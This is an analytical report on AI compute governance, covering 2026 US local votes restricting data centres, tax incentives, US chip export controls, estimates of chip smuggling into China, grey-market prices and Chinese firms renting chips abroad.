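On 3 November 2026, American voters decided on 41 local measures about data centres in 10 states, including 21 in Ohio. UA.News' *US voters back data center restrictions in 40 votes* reported that, by CNBC's count, they sided against the industry in 40 of the 41. The exception was Harwood, a North Dakota town of under 1,000 people, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) cites a different count, which found 44 successful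 restrictions.

Most of the measures restrict data centres without banning them. The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) found that the most common type caps a site's electricity demand, typically at 25 MW. Others pause new projects, for example for 180 days, or give residents a say in large ones. But at least six places voted for bans, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). One Kansas measure places a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it.

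A cap of 25 MW would have allowed the average American data centre that opened between 2010 and 2023, but it rules out the average new one. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues found an average capacity of 21 MW for the earlier sites and around 100 MW for those opening or planned between 2024 and 2030. A 25 MW site could still power about 17,500 AI chips, assuming 10 kilowatts for every eight chips and another 14% for cooling and other overheads. A developer could split a larger project among several towns, unless it was a training cluster.

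Projects that already have approval are often safe from new restrictions, because state law may protect their rights. According to the National Law Review, early market commentary suggests that these sites are gaining value as new ones become harder to build. The restrictions could help companies that secured power and permission early, including former Bitcoin miners.

It is too soon to know which projects the votes will move. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* reports a view among analysts that projects might go to other states. That seems likely, since the measures cover a few dozen places in a country with over 3,000 counties. Developers also tend to choose places with few residents to object. In the data Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues studied, planned data centres are in areas about a fifth as densely populated as areas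 without any.

The sums at stake suggest the same. *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (Ma, 2026) cites a source reporting that local opposition had already blocked or delayed projects worth tens of billions of dollars. A single campus planned in Ohio, where OpenAI has secured 8 GW, may cost more than $500 billion. Matching those 8 GW would take 320 sites at the 25 MW cap.

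State governments could have a much larger effect. Texas accounts for roughly a quarter of the American capacity due by 2030, and its governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, has called for an immediate moratorium. Ohio's governor-elect, Amy Acton, supports a "conditional moratorium" under which companies would pay all their utility costs and employ only union labour. Developers could still build if they met these conditions, so Acton's plan is closer to Ireland's new policy than to Singapore's pause.

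### Do tax breaks and cheap power attract data centres?

The cases of Singapore, Ireland and the American towns show what happens when governments refuse new data centres, but not how strongly developers respond to smaller differences between places. Statistical studies of tax breaks and power prices come closer to measuring this.

In 2018 Georgia exempted large data centres from sales tax on servers and other equipment. Justice and Shepherd (2025), in *Tax Incentive Evaluation*, estimated that the exemption was responsible for 30% of the state's data-centre activity. They used a fixed-effects regression, which removes the influence of lasting differences between places, such as the risk of natural disasters, and controlled for electricity prices, wages and the supply of workers. An evaluation three years earlier had assumed 90%, based on a study of Virginia.

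*Tax Expenditure Evaluation* (2025) applies the same approach to Minnesota. It finds that the share due to the exemption fell from 50% in 2013 to 24% in 2024, and attributes the fall to competition from other states. At least 37 states now subsidise data centres. When so many states do, a tax break mostly keeps a state from losing projects to its neighbours.

Both estimates are uncertain. The regressions measure data-centre activity by employment, which Justice and Shepherd had to estimate from floor area. It is also hard to separate the effect of a tax break from other changes in the same state over the same years, such as the growing number of experienced builders around Atlanta. But even if the exemption caused 50% of the building in Georgia, the other half would have happened without it, and the state would have given up the tax on that half without gaining any extra building.

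A sales-tax exemption would plausibly matter to an AI company because hardware is most of its cost. If hardware costs $30 million per megawatt, Georgia's 4% state tax would add $1.2 million per megawatt. Saving that much through electricity that is three cents per kilowatt-hour cheaper would take more than four years, at about $263,000 per megawatt a year. By then many owners would be replacing the hardware and facing the tax again.

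Sweden tested almost exactly that difference in power prices. From 2017 to mid-2023, it cut its electricity tax for approved data centres from about three euro cents per kilowatt-hour to nearly nothing. Johansson, Kriström and Falck (2023), in *Assessing the welfare effects of electricity tax exemptions in general equilibrium*, estimated the effect with this equation:

log(electricity use) = a + b₁ × log(tax) + b₂ × log(value added)

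The value added is the output of two IT sectors that used about 85% of the electricity in their sample of data centres. In their main models, b₁ was between −0.05 and −0.13, meaning that a 1% lower tax went with 0.05% to 0.13% more electricity use. They call this response low, and it was too low for the tax cut to pass their cost-benefit test. But their figures for approved data centres imply that the tax fell by over 98%, and in this equation a cut that large goes with roughly 24% to 69% more electricity use.

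The estimate rests on only 12 yearly observations, and Johansson and colleagues warn that the correlation could be spurious. They also compared data centres that received the tax cut with ones that the tax authority turned down, and found that the cut increased electricity use. But the two groups were quite different. For example, the authority approved every American-owned data centre, so there were no rejected American-owned ones for comparison. Higher electricity use also doesn't prove that anyone built in Sweden because of the tax cut, since an existing data centre can add servers.

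The response also depends on who is building. *Where the Cloud Rests* (Pan Fang and Greenstein, 2025) studied American data centres in 2018 and 2019. Companies that run data centres for many outside customers preferred to be near those customers in dense cities, despite higher costs. Cloud providers were more sensitive to costs and concentrated their buildings in a few less crowded places. Large AI data centres resemble those of cloud providers, so they are probably more responsive to local rules than the average data centre.

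### When power and equipment are scarce everywhere

A rule can move a data centre only if developers can build it elsewhere. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) expects the world's data centres to use about 950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from 485 in 2025, and expects bottlenecks in the near term. Its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 lists grid connection delays and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment as limits on growth.

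These two kinds of shortage affect displacement differently. If the world is short of chips, a town that refuses a data centre does not reduce total computing power, because the chips go to the next available site. This resembles what happened to Bitcoin mining after China's ban. If chips are plentiful but grid connections are scarce, the refused project has to join another queue, and some computing power arrives years late or never.

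The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* reports that more than 2,500 GW of projects are waiting for grid connections worldwide, including solar farms, batteries and data centres. The IEA estimates that better grid technology and more flexible connection rules could make room for up to 1,600 GW of these projects in the near term. A government that reformed its connection rules might therefore attract more data centres than one that cut their taxes.

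New power plants may follow data centres, but slowly. Ma compared American counties from 2010 to 2024 and estimated that when a county's data-centre floor area grows 2.7-fold, it gains about 3 MW of new generating capacity. New data-centre sites average around 100 MW, so most of their power must come from existing plants or from other counties. The estimated effect jumps three years after a county gets its first data centre, roughly the time it takes to build and connect a power plant, but it is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. A developer could choose a county where it knows a plant is coming, as Ma partly concedes, so the results do not rule out existing power as the main attraction for data centres, although Ma argues that they do.

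### How far does a project move?

For compute governance, the distance matters less than which borders a project crosses:

| Move | Authority that stays the same | Authority that changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From one Ohio town to another | State and federal | Local planning |
| From Ohio to another state | Federal | State energy and tax rules, local planning |
| From Dublin to another EU country | EU | National grid, tax and planning rules |
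| From Singapore to Johor | The operator's home country | The country where the machines stand |

The American ballot measures have not so far weakened the federal government's control over computing power. A data centre that moves from Ohio to Indiana is still in the United States, so federal officials can still inspect it or impose conditions on it. Similarly, a data centre that moved from Dublin to Stockholm would remain under EU law.

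Singapore's pause changed which government had authority over the machines. Singapore avoided the electricity demand of the data centres that went to Johor, but Malaysia rather than Singapore gained the power to inspect them or switch them off. Johor is only a few kilometres away, but Singapore's regulators have no more authority there than they would on another continent. The United States kept some authority through its export rules and through the American cloud companies that build in Malaysia.

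American restrictions would have a similar effect only if they pushed projects out of the country, which probably requires restrictions in more than one state. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues calculate that American data centres would use 2,086 terawatt-hours in 2030 if developers completed every announced project, compared with 606 in a McKinsey forecast they cite. Even without Texas, developers have planned far more sites than they would need to meet the forecast demand. But many of these sites still lack a permit or a power contract, and a developer who can get neither in the United States may look abroad.

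## How well do export controls keep advanced chips out of a country?

US export controls have made the best AI chips scarce and very expensive in China but have not kept them out. By the end of 2025 smugglers had probably brought in several hundred thousand chips, which may have supplied about a third of the country's AI computing power. Prices suggest that smuggling became much harder in 2026. China's government is causing part of the current shortage by holding back chips that the United States has agreed to sell.

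### How the controls work

An export control requires sellers to get a licence before they send certain goods to certain countries or buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, sorts AI chips mainly by their total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each operation

Nvidia's H200, which has the same processing power as the H100 but more memory, performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. According to The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*, the newer B300 performs 14,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 56,000.

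TSMC makes these chips in Taiwan, but American law still applies to them. Under the "foreign direct product rule", the United States claims authority over a chip made abroad if it was produced with certain American technology or software, or in a factory that depends on American equipment. That authority continues after the first sale, so a company in Malaysia that has legally bought a server containing them still needs an American licence to send it on to China.

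American export controls are harder to enforce abroad because other governments have their own laws. Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026) reports that Singapore has said it does not enforce "unilateral export controls imposed by other countries", although it prosecutes fraud on its own soil. Malaysia has required permits for re-exporting advanced American AI chips only since July 2025. Selling the chips is not a crime in China. The controls therefore work mainly by threatening the companies and people that American prosecutors can reach, above all Nvidia and the firms that build servers around its chips.

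### Four years of changing limits

Washington has redrawn the limits for China several times since 2022. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates what Chinese customers legally bought from Nvidia under each version:

| Date | American rule | Legal sales to China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before October 2022 | No general limit on AI chips | About 198,000 A100s |
| October 2022 | Licence for chips above limits on both processing power and connection speed | About 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s |
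| October 2023 | Far stricter limits on processing power | About 1.5 million H20s |
| April 2025 | Licence for the H20 too | H20 sales stop |
| July 2025 | Restriction on the H20 lifted | China restricts imports of it |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips | First deliveries in summer 2026 |

Nvidia responded to the first two rules by redesigning its products. The A800 and H800 were almost as powerful as the A100 and H100, but Nvidia slowed the connections between chips to stay under one of the two limits. The H20 had only about 15% of the H200's processing power but a lot of memory bandwidth, which made it good at running trained models. This was also regulatory arbitrage, but Nvidia changed the product rather than its location or owner.

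Nvidia has kept selling large numbers of chips to China legally by designing products for that market. ChinaTalk's figures for legal imports, which include chips from Nvidia's rival AMD, add up to about 463,000 H100-equivalents. Chips designed for the Chinese market supplied about 400,000 of them, or 86%. Nvidia is still doing this with the RTX Pro 5500, a legal graphics card much weaker than a B300. Chinese customers have ordered more than 6 million of these cards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, but Nvidia could reportedly make only about 3 million in 2027.

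The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) loosened the controls by replacing a presumption that BIS would refuse a licence with a review of each application. It covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200, which Nvidia had not weakened, qualifies, but the B300 does not. Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples, and the buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely.

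The more lenient review applies only to exports from the United States. A chip made in Taiwan therefore qualifies only if it passes through the United States on its way to China, and it incurs a 25% tariff when it enters the United States.

BIS also has to know who the buyer is. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* reports that BIS approved a company called New Matrix, whose listed address in an industrial park near Beijing was an empty building when New York Times reporters visited. Analysts suspected the company was a front for a restricted investment firm, though nobody has proved it.

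### How many licensed chips have arrived?

Very few of Nvidia's H200 chips have reached mainland China. By August 2026 ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reported, citing unnamed sources, that by November several large internet companies had about 10,000 each and some 600,000 more were in Hong Kong without Beijing's permission to enter the mainland.

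Reuters had earlier reported that Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers. If each had received 10,000 chips, the total would be 100,000, a sixth of the reported stockpile. Some small shipments also arrived through intermediaries.

Nvidia's accounts confirm that the trade was small. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reports that the company sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October. That was 2.2% of the $107.6 billion that Nvidia earned from data centres that quarter. The company then stopped these shipments and did not say why.

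At an assumed $25,000 per chip, the $2.4 billion in sales would pay for about 96,000 H200s, far fewer than a stockpile of 600,000. Nvidia may have recorded other sales earlier or not yet recorded them, but the stockpile could also be smaller.

### What prosecutors have proved

Most evidence about smuggling comes from prosecutors and journalists. American authorities had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations by November 2026, according to Outlook India's *Megaspeed Was Investigated By US Agencies In 2024*. Only some of these cases have ended in a conviction.

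KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) reported that Alan Hao Hsu, a Texan businessman, and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty over a smuggling scheme involving $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. The authorities seized some of the chips and stopped others from leaving. About 1,776 are believed to have reached China, far fewer than in the largest alleged schemes.

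The biggest criminal case concerns servers made by the American company Super Micro Computer (Supermicro). In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, prosecutors allege that the company's co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, together with a manager in its Taiwan office and a contractor, arranged for a firm in South-East Asia to buy servers that were really meant for Chinese customers. To deceive inspectors, the group allegedly filled a warehouse with dummy servers after the real ones had gone.

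The prosecutors allege that the group diverted at least $510 million of servers between late April and mid-May 2025. They also allege that most of the South-East Asian firm's servers went to China. News reports often say that the group smuggled $2.5 billion of servers, but that is the value of everything the firm bought in 2024 and 2025.

The contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). His plea is strong evidence that a scheme existed, but it does not establish how many servers reached China or what Liaw knew. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Fortune (2026) reported that his trial had moved from November 2026 to March 2027. The third defendant has not appeared in court. Supermicro is not a defendant and has said that its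 current senior leaders did not know about the scheme (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Singapore is investigating the company separately.

The evidence against Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, is much weaker. Bloomberg reported that the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but that Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's sites found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000. The remaining chips, roughly 50,000, might be in China, or in a warehouse or data centre that the inventory missed.

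On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce and Justice Departments confirmed that they had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 and that the investigation was now criminal, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024*. Nvidia had stopped selling to the company in June 2025. The authorities have disclosed no charges against Megaspeed, according to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*, and the company says its business is lawful.

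Malaysia, where Megaspeed's subsidiary runs data centres, is also investigating. Its prime minister said there was no evidence that the hardware had left the country, according to *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* in Tom's Hardware. Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to count its chips, which could settle the main question if outsiders can check the count.

### From known cases to a total

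The most detailed estimate of smuggling, from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026), is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China by the end of 2025 (90% interval: 290,000 to 1.6 million). The central figure is about 3% of the world's AI computing power and roughly as much as xAI had at the time. The estimate covers only chips that physically entered China, not those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

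Epoch AI estimated that China had acquired about 1.2 million H100-equivalents through legal imports and domestic production. On that basis, smuggled chips would make up 35% of the country's computing power at the central estimate, with an interval of 19% to 57%.

The researchers estimated the total in two ways. They first added up public allegations of diversion from 2024 and 2025, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Supermicro accounts for 141,000 of these and Megaspeed for 111,000, so almost 90% of the alleged total comes from one case that is still awaiting trial and another that has produced no charges.

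Epoch AI knows this and discounts the allegations. It assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers went to China, allows for the possibility that none of the Megaspeed chips did, and treats reporting in general as about 80% accurate. Then it adjusts for smuggling that nobody has discovered:

total smuggled = known cases that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

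A simplified version of the calculation shows how much the result depends on the last number. If three quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of the missing Megaspeed chips and all the chips in the smaller cases reached China, the total would be about 191,000 H100-equivalents. Multiplying by 0.8 to allow for inaccurate reporting leaves about 153,000.

| Share of smuggling detected | Total smuggled (H100-equivalents) |
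| --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.53 million |
| 25% | 612,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 |
| 80% | 191,000 |

Epoch AI's full simulation of diversion has a median of about 530,000 and a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. Changing only the detection rate moves the estimate across almost that whole interval. Nobody has measured this rate for chips, so Epoch AI draws on research into tax evasion, where the authorities detect about 25%, and corporate fraud, where they detect about a third. Its central assumption is 25%, with a range of 10% to 80% in the main text and 10% to 60% in a footnote. Epoch AI sensibly sets the rate above that for drug smuggling because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments.

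At a detection rate of 25%, the simplified version implies that about 460,000 H100-equivalents went undetected, more than three times the amount alleged in the Supermicro case. Many small smugglers could together have moved that many. But if large schemes are easier to catch than small ones, the detection rate by volume may be well above 25%, and the total smuggled lower.

If all of Megaspeed's chips turned out to be in Malaysia, the simplified total at 25% detection would fall from 612,000 to about 434,000.

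### Counting the sellers in China

Epoch AI's other method starts with resale inside China. Sellers need to advertise, so journalists can find them. In 2024, the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors of restricted chips and the New York Times nearly 100. Some sellers described orders of 200 to 300 chips, and one mentioned an order for 2,000.

The estimate multiplies the number of sellers by the chips each one sells in a year, then adds an allowance for chips that bypass the market. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, each moving between about 200 and 12,000 chips, and thought that about 82% of smuggled chips passed through them. With values near the middle of these ranges, the calculation is

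75 sellers × 1,600 chips ÷ 0.82 ≈ 146,000 chips

The highest assumed volume per seller is almost 60 times the lowest, so this method is no more precise than the first. For both years combined, it gives a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents and an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

The final estimate averages random draws from the two methods, with more weight on diversion. This narrows the interval, because an error in one method can cancel an error in the other. But the methods share some evidence. Several cases appear in both lists, and some of the $1 billion of chips that the Financial Times found on sale in China in 2025 may have been Supermicro servers from the indictment. Both methods could therefore be wrong in the same direction, so the real uncertainty is probably wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

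Two other estimates are broadly similar. Grunewald and Fist at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk, a publication about Chinese technology and politics, published its own estimate for 2025.

| Median, in H100-equivalents | 2024 | 2025 | Both years | 90% interval for both years |
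| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNAS, converted by Epoch AI | 103,000 | | | |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 (from CNAS) | 312,000 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

Epoch AI's total is higher partly because Epoch AI assumes that smugglers moved more powerful chips. It believes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300.

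The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because they are not independent. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS, and Epoch AI based its resale model on CNAS's. All three also depend heavily on which cases are public. The press release about the Supermicro indictment alone raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 by 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000.

### What do black-market prices show?

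Comparing prices is a way to test export controls without counting hidden shipments. If banned servers were easy to bring into China, competition between smugglers would push their price there down towards the foreign price plus the cost of smuggling. A large gap between the Chinese and foreign prices means that servers are scarce in China and that bringing in more is difficult or dangerous.

In October 2026 a B300 system that cost about $600,000 elsewhere fetched $2.8 million in China, according to Tom's Hardware. The outlet calls it a "rack", but the price matches that of a server with eight chips. Reports from other months describe how the gap grew:

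| Eight-chip B300 server | Price in China | Price in the US or elsewhere | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late 2025 | 4 million yuan (about $0.59 million) | $0.5 million | 1.2 |
| April 2026 | 7 million yuan ($1 million) | $0.55 million | 1.8 |
| October 2026 | $2.8 million | $0.6 million | 4.7 |
| Early December 2026 | 22 million yuan ($3 million) | $0.77 million to $1.2 million | 2.5 to 3.9 |

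The figures for late 2025 and April come mainly from The Standard, and the dollar conversion for late 2025 comes from Thubron's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*. The December figures come from Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026), which cites the South China Morning Post. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reports an even larger gap, with servers offered in late November for up to $3.4 million, five to six times the American price. All these prices come from a few traders, and the servers may not have sold at the asking prices.

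Even so, the price gap between China and other countries has grown too much to be noise. In late 2025 a Chinese buyer paid only about a fifth more than an American one, which suggests that smugglers could supply the market without much trouble. This fits Epoch AI's finding that smuggling was extensive that year. By October 2026 a buyer with $1 billion could get about 1,670 servers abroad but only 360 in China.

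Traders blamed part of the rise on enforcement. Four sources told Reuters that prices jumped after the Supermicro arrests in March, as a crackdown cut supply. Demand was rising too. Morgan Stanley estimated that Chinese models' share of worldwide AI use rose from 5% to 32% in the year to March 2026, measured in tokens (the small units of text that models process). Higher demand would raise prices even if smugglers brought in as many chips as before, so prices alone don't show how much supply fell.

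The November rule on renting chips abroad cannot explain most of the increase. CNA's source said servers with Blackwell chips already cost more than 20 million yuan by the end of October. Rental prices for B300s in China rose by nearly 10% in the second half of November, so the rule may have pushed prices up somewhat since then.

The price gap that shows scarcity also rewards smuggling. At October's prices, getting one server into China added $2.2 million to its value, or $275,000 per chip. By comparison, the mining machine in the earlier example gained $854 a year from cheaper power. Successful enforcement makes the next shipment more valuable, so the authorities have to keep the risk of getting caught high to hold smuggling steady. Each of the Supermicro defendants faces up to 20 years in prison on the export-control charge alone.

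Price is also a poor measure of how well American controls work when China has restrictions of its own. An eight-chip H200 server cost more than $900,000 in China at the end of October, three times its price a year earlier. By then Washington was willing to license the H200 and Beijing was refusing large imports, so much of the increase must be due to Beijing's policy and rising demand.

### How much does the leak matter?

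Smuggling has mattered much more to China than to the worldwide balance of computing power. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies can use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, out of roughly 20 million worldwide:

| Source of China's computing power | H100-equivalents |
| --- | --- |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 |
| Legal imports | 460,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 |

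If ChinaTalk's total is right, the 70% share held by the five biggest American owners is about 14 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggled compute is 5% of that, and its upper limit is 11%. Smugglers have got many chips past the controls, but far too few to erase the American lead.

However, a national total does not show how much computing power any single AI developer has. The 660,000 H100-equivalents are almost certainly spread among many buyers. If one Chinese company had them all, it would have had about as much computing power as xAI at the end of 2025. Nvidia also says it does not provide service or support for diverted systems. Being dispersed and unsupported makes the chips less useful for the largest training runs. A government worried about the largest models can therefore tolerate some leakage to small buyers more easily than one that wants to keep the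 chips away from any military user, who might need only a few hundred.

The current shortage gives some indication of how many chips China would have bought without the controls, though the exact number is impossible to know. Tom's Hardware puts the supply of AI chips available to Chinese companies in 2026 at up to 3.5 million, against demand of well over 5 million.

### Do the controls help Chinese chipmakers?

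Critics of the controls argue that keeping Nvidia out sends its customers to Huawei and other Chinese companies, which then earn the money to improve their chips. Nvidia's former chief executive Jensen Huang made a similar argument while lobbying for the H200 licences, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*.

Chinese production is growing quickly. In 2026, Huawei should make 1.6 million chips, Alibaba and Baidu about 1 million between them, and the chip designer Cambricon 300,000. In ChinaTalk's count of earlier sales, the average Chinese chip was equivalent to 0.37 of an H100. At that rate, these 2.9 million chips would supply about 1.07 million H100-equivalents, more than the 904,000 from all the earlier Chinese chips in the count. If the critics are right, the controls have held China back for a few years but will make it a stronger competitor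 later.

Chinese chips have not yet replaced Nvidia's. Buyers would not pay around $350,000 for a single B300 if a Huawei chip did the same job for much less. Part of Nvidia's advantage is its CUDA software, which many Chinese developers have written their programs for. That makes switching slow, but the longer they go without a reliable supply from Nvidia, the more reason they have to switch.

China's import limits also weaken the argument that selling it more American chips would hold back Huawei. China restricted imports of the H20 after the United States lifted its own restriction on the chip in July 2025, and it introduced import licences for the H200 after the United States licensed exports. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that Chinese companies must keep most of the chips the United States allows them to buy, thought to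 be up to 100,000 per company, outside the mainland. Officials have also told companies to prefer Chinese chips for running models and to use the limited supply of H200s for training, according to The Information.

China's government is thus protecting its chipmakers from competition with Nvidia, whether or not the United States restricts exports. The American controls may have helped persuade it to do so, because it is risky to depend on a supplier that a foreign government can cut off at any time. Relaxing the controls in 2026 did not restore China's trust in American supply.

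Beijing's restrictions now limit the mainland's supply of H200s more than Washington's do, while the American ban is still the main obstacle to getting B300s. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, so if the Hong Kong stockpile is as large as reported, Beijing could add about 600,000 H100-equivalents to the mainland's supply by approving the imports. That is nearly as much as Epoch AI thinks smugglers delivered in two years.

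## How do firms use chips located in another country?

Companies use chips abroad by renting them over the internet. This was mostly lawful for Chinese AI developers until November 2026, and by most estimates it gave them about 1 million H100-equivalents of computing power, including chips they could not legally import. The main risk for customers is that the chips' owner, the chip maker or a foreign government can end the arrangement, and customers cannot keep the hardware.

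### From purchase to finished model

A rental usually begins when a cloud company buys servers and imports them into a country such as Malaysia. It may put them in its own building, but it often leases space, power and cooling from a data centre company. Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company under criminal investigation, once planned to rent 68.4 megawatts in Malaysia from Bridge Data Centres, according to ChinaTalk.

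The cloud company then signs a second contract, with the AI developer that will use the chips. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, writes that Chinese customers have reserved much of South-East Asia's new capacity for five to seven years. They can also rent from the biggest American companies. Osawa and Holmes, in *Google, Microsoft Help Chinese Firms Skirt Ban on Nvidia Chips*, found that Google and Microsoft were offering Chinese companies Nvidia chips in data centres outside China.

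The developer's engineers can stay in China. They send code and training data to the rented servers, monitor the training remotely and download the finished model. At four bytes per token, 15 trillion tokens of text take up about 60 terabytes and take 13 hours to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second link. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), according to Chiacu, Sanders and Rozen in *US accuses Chinas Moonshot of stealing from Anthropics Fable*. At one byte per parameter, the model would take under 40 minutes to download over the same link.

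The developer never owns the chips, which stay outside China. It can also leave the finished model on the foreign servers, so that only users' questions and the model's answers cross the border.

### Why renting was lawful

American export rules mainly cover the movement of goods and technology. If a Malaysian cloud company bought Nvidia chips and kept them in Malaysia, the export was to that company, and a Chinese customer who used the chips remotely did not cause a second export.

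Tan writes that BIS had the power to attach conditions to the chip sale, such as forbidding the buyer to serve Chinese customers, but had not used it. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that it was unclear whether BIS could police cloud deals at all. Both accounts can be true, because setting a condition on a chip sale is different from having direct authority over a rental contract.

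Chinese companies could also rent chips inside the United States. Selling chips to a company operating there is not an export, even if the company has a foreign parent. Tan suspects that Chinese developers preferred other countries because American intelligence agencies can collect information more easily in the United States.

Chinese customers had wide legal freedom to rent chips. Tan counted at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that had sought restricted American technology through clouds in other countries. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) points out that licences to buy the H200 reportedly capped each Chinese customer at 75,000 chips, but a customer could rent any number of chips, including the more advanced Blackwell models.

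There were some exceptions. A Chinese company needed a licence to own chips abroad, even in Malaysia. ChinaTalk reports that ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and that BIS returned all the applications without acting on them. Customers could also break the law by knowingly using illegally exported chips. In May 2025, BIS warned that cloud companies might need a licence if they knew a Chinese customer would train models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

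Data centres inside China were a separate problem, since the chips could not lawfully reach them. CSET's *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud* found that BIS arguably had the power to restrict a cloud service run from these data centres if "US persons", meaning American individuals or companies, took part in selling it. Otherwise, BIS had no further means to restrict the service.

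### The known cases

| Customer | Provider or place | Chips | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INF Tech | Data centre in Indonesia | About 2,300 Blackwell chips | Reported in November 2025 |
| Tencent | Japanese cloud provider | 15,000 B200s | $1.2 billion deal in December 2025 |
| Moonshot | Thailand | GB300s, number not public | American allegation in July 2026, which China denies |
| Tencent | Oracle | 100,000, model not public | Oracle cancelled the reported lease in November 2026 |

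The 2,300 chips of INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that trains AI systems for finance and science, could probably train a model like DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024. At 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, they have the power of about 5,750 H100s. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, reported using 2.788 million chip-hours to train V3 on H800s, which have the H100's processing power. INF Tech's cluster could supply that in about 20 days. ChinaTalk suspects that Chinese developers understate their computing use and adds half to DeepSeek's figure, which would make it 30 days. Neither number includes failed experiments. Tan describes the cluster as enough to adjust a leading model but orders of magnitude too small to train a new one, which may be true of the largest models of 2026.

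Tencent's 15,000 B200s have about six and a half times the computing power of INF Tech's cluster, if all the chips are the same generation.

In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, a senior White House technology official, said that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia GB300 chips and used them in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". He gave no chip count and published no evidence with the statement. A spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, quoted by Chiacu and colleagues, called his comments "entirely unfounded". Moonshot did not immediately respond. The legal question depends on whether "acquired" means bought or rented. Buying the servers would have required an American licence, but renting them from a Thai company that had imported them lawfully would not.

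Technical evidence also cannot show whether Chinese developers rented chips in Johor or used smuggled ones in China. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded that six leading models from four Chinese developers show signs of training on Blackwell chips. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, names the developers as DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group. Even if DePue is right, the signs would look the same in either case.

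Most of the rented capacity that outsiders can trace is near Singapore. Sites in Johor and Batam whose tenants are probably Chinese added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026, according to ChinaTalk's analysis of Epoch AI data. Three Johor sites, two run by the data centre company DayOne and one by Bridge, hold about 94% of the overseas computing power that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. Most of the rest is at an Oracle site in Batam.

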